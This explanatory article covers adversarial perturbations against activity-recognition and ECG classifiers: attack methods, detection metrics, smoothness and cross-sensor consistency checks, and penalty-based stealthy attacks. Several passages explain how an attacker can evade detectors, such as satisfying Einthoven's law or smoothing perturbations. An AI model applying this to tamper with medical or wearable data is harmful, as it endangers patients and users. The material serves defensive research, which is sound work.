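# Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Wearable and Physiological Sensor Signals

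## What is an adversarial perturbation of a sensor signal, and what does it mean to detect one?

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, that somebody deliberately makes to an input so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) gives a wrong answer. On a smartwatch, the input is a stretch of motion sensor readings, and the right alteration can change the answer from "walking" to "sitting" while the wearer is still walking. Detecting the perturbation means deciding from the readings whether somebody has altered them. Ordinary variation makes this harder. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, point out that readings differ a good deal even when one person repeats one activity under similar conditions.

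### How a wearable classifier works

Activity recognition is the classification of what a person is doing from sensor data. The usual sensors are the accelerometer, which measures acceleration; the gyroscope, which measures rate of rotation; and the magnetometer, which measures the magnetic field and so gives orientation. Some devices also have electrodes that measure the electrical activity of the heart (ECG) or brain (EEG). Each sensor produces one or more streams of numbers, called channels. An accelerometer has three, one for each axis.

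MHEALTH, a public dataset that many attack papers use, is an example of such data. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *MHEALTH* (2014) page, ten volunteers wore sensors on the chest, right lower arm and left ankle while doing 12 activities outside the laboratory. Some activities lasted a minute (standing, sitting, lying, walking, climbing stairs, cycling, jogging, running) and others ran to twenty repetitions (waist bends, arm raises, knee bends, jumps). The arm and ankle units each recorded acceleration, rate of turn and magnetic field on three axes, for 18 channels. The chest unit added three channels of acceleration and two of ECG, for a total of 23. Every channel has 50 readings a second (50 Hz), and a further column holds the label, which is the number of the activity under way.

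A classifier usually takes in a recording one short window at a time. *STAR-RL* (Kurniawan, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, cuts MHEALTH into 10-second windows of 500 time steps and starts a new window every 50 steps. With 23 channels, each window holds 11,500 numbers. Before windowing, many systems filter the signals. The channels are also normalised, because metres per second squared, degrees per second and millivolts have no common scale. *STAR-RL* subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed from the training data. It uses volunteers 1 to 8 for training, volunteer 9 for tuning and volunteer 10 for testing.

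Other choices are just as common. Sah and Ghasemzadeh, for example, use only the accelerometers, windows of 128 readings (2.56 seconds), and a scale from −1 to 1. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation on Kurniawan's scale but a twentieth of the whole range on Sah and Ghasemzadeh's, so two papers that report the same perturbation size may describe quite different signals.

Older classifiers work from summary statistics of each window, such as means and variances, while neural networks can take the raw window. Both output a label, which a neural network chooses by scoring every activity and picking the highest. During training, an algorithm uses the gradient of a loss to adjust the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker can also compute the gradient with respect to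 the readings instead of the parameters.

### The perturbed input and its size

Here x is the original window, y is its correct label and f is the classifier. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, with one entry for each number in the window, and submits x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x + δ) is anything other than y. A targeted attack succeeds if f(x + δ) equals a label t that the attacker chose beforehand. The attack success rate is the share of attacked windows on which the attack succeeds. Targeted and untargeted rates are not comparable because they count different outcomes as success.

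A norm boils δ down to a single size. Three are in general use:

- L0 counts the numbers that changed.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest single change.

Whether a perturbation is small depends on the norm used to measure it. If every one of the 11,500 numbers in an MHEALTH window moves by 0.1, L0 is 11,500, L-infinity is 0.1 and L2 is about 10.7. If only one number moves, but by 10.7, L2 is still about 10.7, while L0 is 1 and L-infinity is 10.7. On Kurniawan's scale, that single change is a spike more than ten standard deviations high.

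An adversarial perturbation differs from noise in its direction. Sah and Ghasemzadeh note that classifiers misclassify adversarially perturbed inputs far more often than inputs with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

The attacker needs information about the classifier to find a good direction. White-box access means full knowledge of the classifier, including its parameters, so the attacker can compute gradients directly. Black-box access means the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, though definitions vary. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, use a strict definition in which the attacker sees the predicted label but no probabilities and has no access to the classifier's training data. They work around this restriction by training a second network to imitate the first and then attacking the imitation, expecting that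 a perturbation that works on one will often work on the other.

### Four standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

J is the loss, ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the input, and ε sets the size of the step. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every reading with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. A targeted attack replaces y with the wrong label t and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for t. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that the method works because neural networks behave too much like linear functions, in which thousands of tiny changes that all push the output the same way add up to a large change.

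The basic iterative method (BIM, also called iFGSM) repeats a smaller step of size α:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y))}

If a reading differs from its original value by more than ε, Clip moves it to the nearest value within ε of the original. BIM recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can follow a curved loss where FGSM overshoots.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes repeated steps, and after each one it projects δ back to the nearest point within a chosen norm limit. When the limit is on the L-infinity norm, this projection is the same as BIM's clipping. Definitions of these methods vary between papers. The iFGSM formula in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) has no clipping, so only the step size and the number of steps bound the change.

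The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) turns the problem round. FGSM, BIM and PGD fix a size limit and look for an error within it; C&W asks for the error and looks for the smallest δ that produces it. In its usual form the attacker minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ)

where g stays above zero until the target label has the highest score, and c sets how much the error counts against the size.

The four formulas limit only a norm and contain no term for how the altered signal looks. The earliest large study on time series found that a larger ε does not always make an error more likely, although the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a larger ε as making both an error more likely and the change easier for a person to see.

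### The first demonstrations on time series and wearables

That study is *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019). Researchers had by then been studying adversarial attacks on images for five years, but Ismail Fawaz and colleagues could find only one earlier attack on time series, against a nearest-neighbour classifier on a single simulated dataset.

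They used the UCR archive, the standard collection of test problems in the field. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) traces its growth from 16 datasets in 2002 to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018. It includes ECG and motion data as well as coffee spectrographs and engine noise. Most series are z-normalised (shifted and scaled to mean zero and standard deviation one) so that a slightly closer camera or a different sensor offset does not affect the result. The paper also reports critics' objections that the patterns are aligned and equal in length, although natural walking cycles vary in duration by 10% or more, and that every series belongs to exactly one known class. A detector that does well on this data has not been tested on the irregular stretches between activities.

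Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on each of the 85 datasets then available and attacked it with white-box access, mostly at ε = 0.1. FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. The same altered series also reduced the accuracy of a second network with a different design, by 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for BIM. When they varied ε on a dataset of engine noise, FGSM stopped working at larger values, while BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero. They attributed FGSM's failure to its changing every point by the full ε, whether or not that helped the attack. Short series were the hardest to attack. One dataset with only 24 readings per series required an ε of 0.3 or more, which is consistent with the attack relying on the combined effect of many small changes.

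*Adar* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2019) gave the early demonstration for wearables the same year. Simple attacks at test time cut the accuracy of one activity-recognition network from 95.1% to 3.4%, and that of a convolutional network from 93.1% to 16.8%. In the worst case, retraining the first network with perturbed examples raised its robustness to the attacks by 49.1% but lowered its accuracy on clean data by 13.2%. These figures show that the classifiers were fragile, but they don't measure whether a person or program could have told the altered signals from real ones.

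### Where tampering could occur

The formulas add δ to recorded readings, which in most experiments the researcher has already normalised and cut into windows. In a real system, this corresponds to an attacker who can alter data between the sensor and the classifier, for instance in storage or transmission. This assumption favours the attacker most, since it lets them set each reading as they like.

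Tampering at the sensor differs because the change has to pass through the hardware and the filtering that follows. *Beyond Input Stability*, a preprint on cardiac wearables, lists signal injection at the physical layer among the threats that robustness to perturbations with small Lp norms does not cover. An attacker may also control only part of the system. *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023) considers the case where only some sensors are compromised and the defender wants to identify them. With 23 channels from three parts of the body, that restriction can help the defender, because an altered wrist signal still has to be consistent with the signal from an uncompromised ankle sensor to escape detection.

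An attacker can also tamper with the training data, which is called poisoning. In *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (2022), the attacker changes labels instead of signals. The inputs at test time are then genuine, so a detector that inspects incoming windows cannot find the attack. Perturbation detectors address evasion, in which the attacker alters the input at test time.

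### Three different meanings of "imperceptible"

Papers often call a perturbation small, imperceptible and stealthy, but these are three claims that need separate evidence. "Small" means that the perturbation has a small norm, "imperceptible" means that a person does not notice it, and "stealthy" means that a detector does not flag it.

The norm of a perturbation is calculated without an observer, so it does not establish whether a person would notice the change. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible because ε is small, but they did not test this with human viewers. Sokerin and colleagues argue that formally small changes to time series are often easy to spot by eye or with a simple detector, partly because an abrupt wobble shows up in a smooth curve. Conversely, a change with a large norm can be hard to notice. Shifting a recording of someone walking by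 a fifth of a second produces a large L2 difference, because each peak now lines up with a slope in the original, yet the result looks like ordinary walking.

A claim that people cannot notice a perturbation has to be tested on people, and for sensor signals it is not obvious what to ask them. Most people can tell that an altered photograph still shows a panda, but Karim and colleagues observe that telling the classes of a time series apart may take expertise. A viewer may therefore miss a perturbation because the signal looks natural, or because they do not know what a natural signal looks like. The second reason is more likely for a layperson looking at a magnetometer trace than for a cardiologist looking at an ECG.

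Whether a perturbation is detected depends on the detector and on what the attacker knows about it, so calling one "undetected" means little without specifying both. The detector may be a statistical test with a threshold, or a model trained on signal windows labeled clean (0) or perturbed (1). A change that is invisible in a plot may show up clearly in a statistic. A detector trained on one attack may miss another, and an attacker who knows the detector can design a perturbation to evade it, which is called an adaptive attack.

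### Measuring detection

Suppose a researcher runs a detector on 1,000 windows, half of them perturbed, and gets these invented counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbed windows | 400 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 500 |
| Clean windows | 50 (false positives) | 450 (true negatives) | 500 |

The true-positive rate, also called the detection rate, is the share of perturbed windows that the detector flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean windows that it flags, here 50 of 500, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all windows that it labels correctly, here 850 of 1,000, or 85%. With equal numbers of clean and perturbed windows, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

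F1 combines the true-positive rate with precision, which is the share of flagged windows that really are perturbed (400 of 450, or 89%). It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives in the table. Here it is 800 / 950, or 0.84. A detector can score well above zero even if it can't tell perturbed windows from clean ones. On the same 1,000 windows, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, and one that flags a random half of them scores about 0.5.

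Most detectors produce a score, and the researcher picks the threshold above which a window is flagged. Lowering the threshold can raise the true-positive and false-positive rates but never lower them. A true-positive rate alone therefore proves very little, since a detector that flags every window achieves 100%. F1 and accuracy also depend on the mix of clean and perturbed windows, and an even split in a test set is chosen for convenience rather than to match real use.

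The true-positive rate also depends on which perturbed windows it counts. The classifier still labels some attacked windows correctly, and a detector that catches mainly those prevents little harm. The true-positive rate is more informative alongside the attack success rate if it covers only the windows where the attack succeeded.

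## Why does a small perturbation stand out in a motion or heart signal?

A detector has to rely on patterns that genuine signals share and that the attacker's change disturbs. In signals from the body, readings taken a fiftieth of a second apart are usually close in value, and readings from different channels have to be consistent because they come from the same body. The noisier the genuine signals are, the larger a disturbance has to be before a detector can detect it.

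### Smoothness

A limb has mass, and muscles take time to build up and release force, so acceleration changes gradually in most ordinary movement. Straczkiewicz (2026), in *Sampling Frequency Requirements for Estimating Physical Activity Metrics from Wearable Accelerometer Data*, measured this in 315 hours of labelled recordings from 321 people, drawn from 11 public datasets and converted to 50 readings a second. The strongest frequency was about 1.5 Hz at the thigh and 1.7 Hz at the trunk in walking, 2.5 to 2.7 Hz in running, 0.9 Hz at the thigh in cycling, and below 0.35 Hz in sitting or standing still.

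Each step also contains components faster than the movement's strongest frequency. At the thigh, 60% of the power of walking was below 5 Hz and 88% was below 10 Hz. For running, 62% was below 5 Hz, 85% below 10 Hz and 94% below 15 Hz. A perturbation that changes every reading independently of its neighbours has its power spread evenly from 0 to 25 Hz, the whole range that 50 readings a second can represent. This puts 60% of its power above 10 Hz, compared with only 12% for walking.

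The heart's signal is faster than the motion signal. Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, put the fundamental frequency of the QRS complex (the tall spike in each heartbeat) at about 10 Hz and that of the T wave (the rounded hump after it) at 1 to 2 Hz. In adults, most of the diagnostic information lies below 100 Hz. They recommend that ECG machines preserve frequencies up to at least 150 Hz, which takes about 500 readings a second. Keeping only 1 to 30 Hz gives a stable trace that is mostly free of artefacts, but it distorts the small, rapid deflections that cardiologists measure. A defender therefore can't just remove the perturbation by filtering out all the high frequencies.

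### A worked example

Take a sine wave of amplitude 1 that completes one cycle a second, sampled 50 times a second. An attacker adds 0.1 to some readings and subtracts 0.1 from the rest, choosing each sign independently. A signal's energy is the sum of its squared values. The sine's energy averages 0.5 per reading, and the perturbation's is 0.1² = 0.01, or 2% of the sine's.

We now replace each reading with the difference between it and the next one. The differences of the sine form another sine, with amplitude 2 sin(π/50) ≈ 0.126 and average energy 0.0079. The differences of the perturbation are 0 where two neighbouring signs agree and ±0.2 where they don't. Each case occurs half the time, so their average energy is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. The perturbation now has about 2.5 times the energy of the sine, up from a fiftieth before differencing.

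The result depends on the shape of the perturbation far more than on its size. Every perturbation in this table has the same L-infinity norm, 0.1:

| Perturbation | Energy, relative to the sine | Energy of the differences, relative to the sine's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign alternates at every reading | 2% | 5.1 |
| Independent signs | 2% | 2.5 |
| Sign flips every 5 readings | 2% | 1.0 |
| Sign flips every 25 readings | 2% | 0.2 |
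| 1 Hz sine | 1% | 0.01 |

No smoothness test can detect a 1 Hz sine wave added to a 1 Hz sine signal. The sum is still a 1 Hz sine, slightly taller, shorter or shifted in time, and a person who swings an arm a little harder produces a similar signal.

For independent signs of size ε on a sine of amplitude A and frequency f, sampled s times a second, the ratio in the last column is

(ε/A)² / sin²(πf/s)

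With ε/A still 0.1 and 50 readings a second, the ratio falls to about 1 at a walking pace of 1.6 Hz and to 0.35 at a running pace of 2.7 Hz. The faster components of real steps lower it further. Doubling the sampling rate roughly quadruples the ratio, because genuine readings move closer together while the perturbation's jumps stay the same size.

For an ECG at 500 readings a second, the ratio for a 10 Hz wave is again 2.5, because 10/500 equals 1/50. For a 2 Hz wave it is 63, so jitter a tenth as high as the slow T wave stands out far more than jitter a tenth as high as the faster QRS spike. The MHEALTH dataset has only 50 ECG readings a second, which lowers the ratio for a 10 Hz wave to 0.03 and makes the genuine heartbeat look rougher than the perturbation.

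### What real perturbations look like

Treating the signs as independent is a simplification, because FGSM takes them from a gradient, and neighbouring gradient entries often share a sign. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that FGSM perturbations consist largely of square waves, which hold one level for a stretch and then jump to another. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) also reports square-wave artefacts from PGD and describes them as physiologically implausible. Real gradient-sign perturbations can therefore belong in the middle rows of the table, where the total energy of the differences no longer reliably indicates tampering.

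Each jump is still large, at 0.2 in the example, while the clean sine never moves by more than 0.126 between consecutive readings. A detector that checks the largest jump in a window as well as the total might find a perturbation that flips rarely. But bodies also produce sudden changes. *The Use of Inertial Measurement Units*, a literature review, cites a 1997 study in which upper-body acceleration ranged from 0.5 to 5 Hz but heel strikes produced frequencies up to 60 Hz. *Every Step Counts*, which tests step counting in people with neurological conditions, also places walking mostly below 5 Hz, with impacts and rapid limb movements as exceptions.

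Other descriptions stress the fast part of the perturbation. *SWAP* (2023) describes sawtooth patterns with very sharp peaks. In *SCAR*, a preprint on ECG attacks, Jia and Liao (2025) plot the spectrum of a standard PGD perturbation and find high-frequency noise, while their own smooth perturbation stays below 15 Hz. These accounts are more compatible than they seem because a square wave has both slow plateaus and fast edges, and the mix depends on how often the sign flips.

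Researchers disagree about which part of a perturbation people notice. Gu and colleagues think people notice level shifts but mistake rapid oscillation for noise, so their attack removes the low frequencies from the perturbation. *ECGadv* (2019) takes nearly the opposite position and uses smoothness to measure how similar two curves look. Jia and Liao also argue that cardiologists recognise rapid jitter as non-biological. Gu and colleagues' main evidence is an L2 norm about 17.4% smaller than that of competing attacks, but an L2 norm can't show what a viewer would notice. A program that computes differences finds a perturbation more easily when the same amount of energy is moved to higher frequencies.

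### Why images hide small changes better

The same attack can leave a photograph looking untouched but produce visible artefacts in a plotted time series. Sokerin and colleagues show an example of each side by side, and *SWAP* makes the same comparison using the FGSM attack. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to dimension. Altering one of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph changes only a dot, whereas a time series has a single row of values, so altering one reading is more like altering a whole line of the image.

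The way people view the two kinds of data probably adds to this. A photograph shows a value as brightness, and a slight change in brightness is easy to miss in a textured area such as fur or gravel, where neighbouring pixels already differ a good deal. A plot shows a value as height, so the same change bends a thin line on a blank background, and an arm swing has no similar texture to hide the bend.

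A person can see the roughness that a small perturbation adds to a plotted signal, but hardly anyone looks at a smartwatch's accelerometer trace in daily use. This visibility matters more for ECGs, which clinicians do read. A detector for motion data has to calculate the roughness instead.

### Agreement between channels

A perturbed signal can be smooth in every channel and still be impossible, because the channels are inconsistent with each other. To check for this, a defender takes an equation that genuine readings satisfy, moves every term to one side, and computes the value, called the residual. The residual is close to zero for a genuine window, and a large value suggests that someone has changed at least one channel or that a sensor has failed.

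**Gravity.** The three axes of an accelerometer at rest give a total of about 1 g, whichever way the device is lying. The residual is

r = √(x² + y² + z²) − 1

with the readings in units of g. A defender who receives normalised data has to undo the scaling first, because the equation holds only in physical units. Straczkiewicz uses the same quantity, with negative values set to zero, as a measure of activity, and notes that differences in calibration between devices remain in it.

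Suppose a device lies flat, so that x and y are 0 and z is 1 g. Adding 0.1 g to z gives a residual of 0.1 g, but adding it to x gives only √1.01 − 1, or about 0.005 g. The test responds to changes along gravity but barely to sideways ones, which look like a slight tilt.

**Rotation.** A device cannot tilt without turning, and the gyroscope measures turning. If g is the gravity vector as the sensor measures it and ω is the rate of rotation, then

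dg/dt = −ω × g

where × is the vector cross product. In words, when the device turns one way, gravity appears to turn the other way at the same rate. The residual is dg/dt + ω × g. In the last example, the sideways change of 0.1 g corresponds to a tilt of 5.7 degrees. If it appears between one reading and the next, a fiftieth of a second apart, the gyroscope should show nearly 290 degrees a second. On a device lying still it shows almost nothing.

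This equation cannot check rotation about the vertical axis, because that rotation does not change the measured direction of gravity. Movement also adds its own acceleration to the reading, so on a swinging arm the defender first has to estimate which part of the reading is gravity. Errors in that estimate enter the residual and are largest during vigorous activity.

A magnetometer covers the first weakness, because the direction of the magnetic field obeys the same equation and is seldom vertical. In *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues (2019) built a smartphone detector based on this relation. It calculates the motion from each sensor and measures the mean squared difference between the results. The attackers disturbed the gyroscope with sound or the magnetometer with a magnetic field, both cruder than an adversarial perturbation. The detector works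 because each kind of interference affects only one of the two sensors.

Tharayil and colleagues compared this check between sensors with a model that inspects one sensor alone. An attacker who can write any values into that sensor can replay an old, genuine recording, and no anomaly test on that sensor alone will detect it. Comparing sensors can expose the replay because the second sensor records a different motion. But the comparison has to tolerate the noise of both sensors, and it fails if the attacker controls all of them. Iron beams, electric motors and even the phone's own speaker also alter the field the magnetometer measures.

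**ECG leads.** A lead is a voltage between electrodes. Lead I is left arm minus right arm, lead II is left leg minus right arm, and lead III is left leg minus left arm. If leads I and III are added together, the left arm cancels out, so

II = I + III

at every instant. This is Einthoven's law, and its residual is II − I − III. Kligfield and colleagues explain that modern machines measure only two of these leads and calculate the third. In an untouched digital recording the residual is therefore zero apart from rounding, which makes this a much sharper test than the ones for motion sensors. A standard 12-lead ECG has only eight independent signals, leaving four relations of this kind to check.

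An attack that doesn't preserve the law is easy to detect. If FGSM moves each of the three leads up or down by 10 microvolts, the residual is a sum of three terms of ±10, so its size is always 10 or 30 microvolts and never zero. Even the smooth perturbation of Jia and Liao may fail this test, because its three constraints limit amplitude, frequency range and smoothness but don't tie one lead to another. The test needs three leads, so it can't be used on a single-lead smartwatch or on MHEALTH, which has only two ECG channels.

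### How an attacker can satisfy the equations

Einthoven's law is linear, so an attacker can easily satisfy it by changing leads I and III in any way and changing lead II by the sum of those changes. The clean recording and the perturbation then both satisfy the law, so the perturbed recording does too, and the residual stays at zero however large the perturbation is.

An attacker who obeys the law relating the limb leads can choose only eight of the twelve leads freely. The size limit also becomes tighter. If leads I and III both rise by 10 microvolts, lead II has to rise by 20, so an attacker limited to 10 microvolts per lead has to halve the changes to I and III. These restrictions may not be enough to protect the classifier. An attacker who tampers at the electrodes doesn't need to know the law, since the machine calculates the remaining limb leads from the altered voltages.

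The equations for gravity and rotation are harder to satisfy because they involve squares and products of readings. An attacker who controls every sensor on a unit could still invent a slightly different movement and calculate what each sensor would have recorded. Controlling only the accelerometer leaves much less freedom. If the device turns slowly and has no acceleration besides gravity, the genuine gyroscope readings determine how the measured direction of gravity must change, and the attacker can choose only the starting direction. The attacker then has two angles to choose for a 10-second window, instead of 1,500 accelerometer readings. In practice, noise loosens this restriction because the defender has to accept residuals that are merely close to zero.

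### Noise that hides a perturbation

The noise floor is the level of variation that remains in a signal or residual when nobody has tampered with it. For detection, how steady this level is matters more than how large it is. If a residual contains independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of exactly σ, and a detector averages the squared residual over 500 readings, that average varies by about 6% from window to window. A perturbation that adds independent changes of 0.44σ raises the average by 19%, three times that variation, so the detector could find a perturbation less than half the size of the noise.

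Real noise is rarely that steady. If its energy doubles whenever the wearer reaches for a cup, the defender has to either accept many false alarms or set the threshold above the doubled level, which lets a perturbation of 0.44σ pass easily. Defenders may not know the baseline noise level either. Straczkiewicz calculated an activity measure that normally subtracts each device's own noise, but he had to set the noise term to zero because the datasets did not consistently include the stationary recordings needed to estimate it.

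In an ECG, different kinds of noise can hide different kinds of perturbation:

- Baseline wander is a slow rise and fall of the whole trace, which breathing and body movement cause. It can hide a smooth perturbation of low frequency.
- Muscle noise comes from the electrical activity of other muscles. It is fast and irregular, much like a perturbation with independent signs. Interference from power lines is also fast, but it keeps to a fixed frequency and is easier to remove.
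- Electrode movement can shift the level of the trace abruptly, as the edge of a square wave does.

Filters remove some of this noise but can also distort the signal. Kligfield and colleagues warn that a traditional analogue filter that removes frequencies below 0.5 Hz can distort the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, which doctors examine for signs of a heart attack. Newer digital filters can remove baseline wander without that distortion.

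Natural noise can be much stronger than an attack. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) filtered 2,678 ECGs and added recordings of baseline wander, electrode movement and what they label motion artefact. They scaled the combined noise to between a tenth and a third of the heart signal's power (5 to 10 decibels weaker). The ±0.1 perturbation in the worked example had a fiftieth of its signal's power. Noise alone reduced the diagnostic F1 score of a classifier trained on clean recordings by up to 0.18. A detector that treats every rough window or doubtful classification as an attack would therefore raise many false alarms on patients who had only moved.

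Motion sensors pick up similar disturbances. A loose strap lets a watch slide and knock against the wrist, which adds jolts that the arm did not make. Vehicles also add vibration. Straczkiewicz cites earlier work that recognised driving from vibrations between about 10 and 16 Hz, where walking has little power and an independent perturbation has a good deal. Irregular gestures also spread their power over a wide range of frequencies. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight*, which uses an accelerometer to judge when movement has corrupted an ECG, contrasts them with walking, whose power is concentrated in a narrow peak near 1 to 2 Hz.

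A threshold that suits a steady walk may falsely flag a bus ride, but loosening it for the bus lets more perturbations through during the walk. A detector could adjust its threshold to the activity, but it usually gets the activity from the classifier under attack. Some attacks also make larger changes to the signals from noisier sensors, where a defender has to tolerate larger residuals.

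## How do penalties on size and shape keep a perturbation inconspicuous?

An attacker who wants a perturbation to go unnoticed needs both a wrong label and an inconspicuous signal. Most attacks of this kind combine the two aims in one formula, and look for the δ that minimises

L(x + δ) + λ · P(δ)

L is a classification loss, which falls as the classifier gets closer to the wrong answer the attacker wants. P is a penalty that rises as the perturbation becomes more conspicuous by some chosen measure, and λ sets the penalty's weight. C&W has this form, with the squared L2 norm as P. Its constant c multiplies the classification term instead of the penalty, so raising c has the same effect as lowering λ.

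### Hard limits and penalties

FGSM, BIM and PGD instead use a hard limit, which keeps P(δ) at or below a fixed ε. A δ that minimises the penalised sum also solves the hard-limit problem with ε set to P(δ), because any perturbation with a lower classification loss must have a larger penalty. The reverse can fail for a neural network, because its loss is not convex and some values of ε correspond to no value of λ.

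The two approaches still tend to produce different perturbations. A hard limit gives the attacker no reason to stay below it. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) observe in *Time series adversarial attacks* that BIM's clipping often leaves a sawtooth pattern between −ε and +ε. Lowering ε makes the pattern harder to see, but the attack then succeeds less often. With a penalty, every increase in P raises the loss the attacker is minimizing, so the perturbation grows only while growth lowers the rest of the loss by more. However, a penalty guarantees nothing about any single window. A window that is hard to misclassify may end up with a large perturbation, or with one too small to change the label.

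In principle, raising λ can only make the attack weaker. Suppose an attacker solves the problem exactly with λ = 1 and then with λ = 2, and the solutions have losses L₁ and L₂ and penalties P₁ and P₂. Each solution is the best one for its own λ, so

L₁ + P₁ ≤ L₂ + P₂

L₂ + 2P₂ ≤ L₁ + 2P₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives P₂ ≤ P₁, so the penalty cannot rise. The first line then gives L₂ ≥ L₁, so the classification loss cannot fall. As expected, Pialla and colleagues found that a heavier smoothness penalty led to fewer successful attacks on two datasets.

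In practice, a shape penalty need not make an attack less successful. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) report in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* that penalties on the frequency components of a perturbation markedly increased the effectiveness of attacks. Real attacks search by gradient descent and seldom find the exact minimum, so the penalty may have steered the search towards frequencies on which the classifier relied.

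### Size

The L2 and L-infinity norms are the simplest penalties. Neither depends on the order of the readings, so an attacker could shuffle δ in time without changing either norm. They also don't depend on the underlying signal, so a change of 0.1 carries the same penalty on a flat stretch as in the middle of a heel strike.

A toy signal of eight readings shows how much this leaves out. The signal is flat apart from one pulse:

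0 0 0 2 0 0 0 0

Perturbation A raises every reading by 1, and perturbation B delays the pulse by one reading:

A: 1 1 1 3 1 1 1 1

B: 0 0 0 0 2 0 0 0

Suppose perturbation A adds 1 to each of eight readings, while perturbation B subtracts 2 from one reading, adds 2 to the next, and leaves the other six unchanged. Both have a squared L2 norm of 8, so an L2 penalty treats them as equally conspicuous. An L-infinity penalty favours A, because its largest change is 1 and B's is 2. But A resembles a sensor with a badly wrong offset, whereas B delays a peak by one reading. At 50 readings a second, that is a delay of 20 milliseconds, which is unremarkable in a human movement.

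### Smoothness

Pialla and colleagues set out to remove the sawtooth. Their smooth gradient method (SGM) minimises

−μ · KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + α · ‖δ‖₂ + λ · Σ |δₜ − δₜ₊₁|

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The minus sign makes the attack push the classifier's output away from its original answer. The last term, a fused-lasso penalty, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring entries of δ. With λ at zero, the attack penalises only size and is called the gradient method (GM).

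On the toy signal, the fused-lasso term is 0 for A, because all the entries of δ are equal, and 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 for B. The term therefore penalises rapid oscillation but not constant shifts of any size, even though Gu and colleagues think people notice shifts in level most.

The fused lasso does little to prevent a single sharp edge. A rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty whether it takes one step or fifty. With squared differences, the one-step jump would still add 1, but an even fifty-step ramp would add only 0.02. The fused lasso therefore limits how often and how far δ goes up and down, but it can leave sudden steps that a test of the largest jump would detect.

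To compare results, Pialla and colleagues use a separate score, the average of

(xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)²

over the series. This is the squared change in slope, so it is zero for a straight line and high for a jagged one. By this score SGM produced the smoothest series of the attacks they compared and BIM the roughest. The score has gaps of its own. The toy signal, A and B all get the same value, because neither raising a pulse nor delaying it changes the slopes around it.

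Pialla and colleagues ran the attacks on all 128 datasets of the 2018 UCR archive against InceptionTime, a deep network for time series. SGM succeeded about as often as BIM and used less L2 noise on most datasets. GM beat SGM on almost all of them, which is the tradeoff for smoothness. In an example from the Beef dataset, they judged that only SGM's change was invisible to the naked eye, although it had the largest L2 norm of all the attacks shown. The conference version, *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks* (2022), also reports that smooth perturbations are harder to see.

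The 2023 study includes a detector as well. For each dataset, Pialla and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell original series from perturbed ones, with equal numbers of each (chance is 50%):

| Attack | What restrains the perturbation | Detector accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIM | L-infinity limit of 0.1 | 61.99% |
| GM, clipped | L2 penalty and L-infinity limit of 0.1 | 56.97% |
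| GM | L2 penalty | 56.50% |
| C&W | squared L2 penalty | 55.70% |
| SGM | L2 and smoothness penalties | 54.53% |

SGM was the hardest attack to detect, but smoothness explains only a small part of its advantage over BIM. Detection accuracy fell by 5.5 points from BIM to GM, which has no smoothness term, and by another 2 points from GM to SGM. All five accuracies are close to chance, and Pialla and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper detector might have done better. The test counted every perturbed series, including those on which the attack had failed.

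Smooth perturbations were easy to train against. When Pialla and colleagues retrained the classifier with SGM examples, SGM's success rate fell on 122 of the 128 datasets and dropped to zero on 72. They suggest that the perturbed series lie so close to the originals that a slightly more robust classifier resists them.

Gu and colleagues remove low frequencies instead of high ones. They also restrict the perturbation to shapelets, the short stretches of a series that best distinguish its class, leaving the rest of the window untouched. Attacks on ECGs often smooth the perturbation by filtering it, and some attacks relax the limit where the signal itself is changing quickly.

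### Statistical features

A perturbation can also stay inconspicuous by leaving the summary statistics of a window unchanged. This is the idea behind TSA-STAT, the attack that Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, describe. For each chosen feature S, they require

|S(x′) − S(x)| ≤ ε

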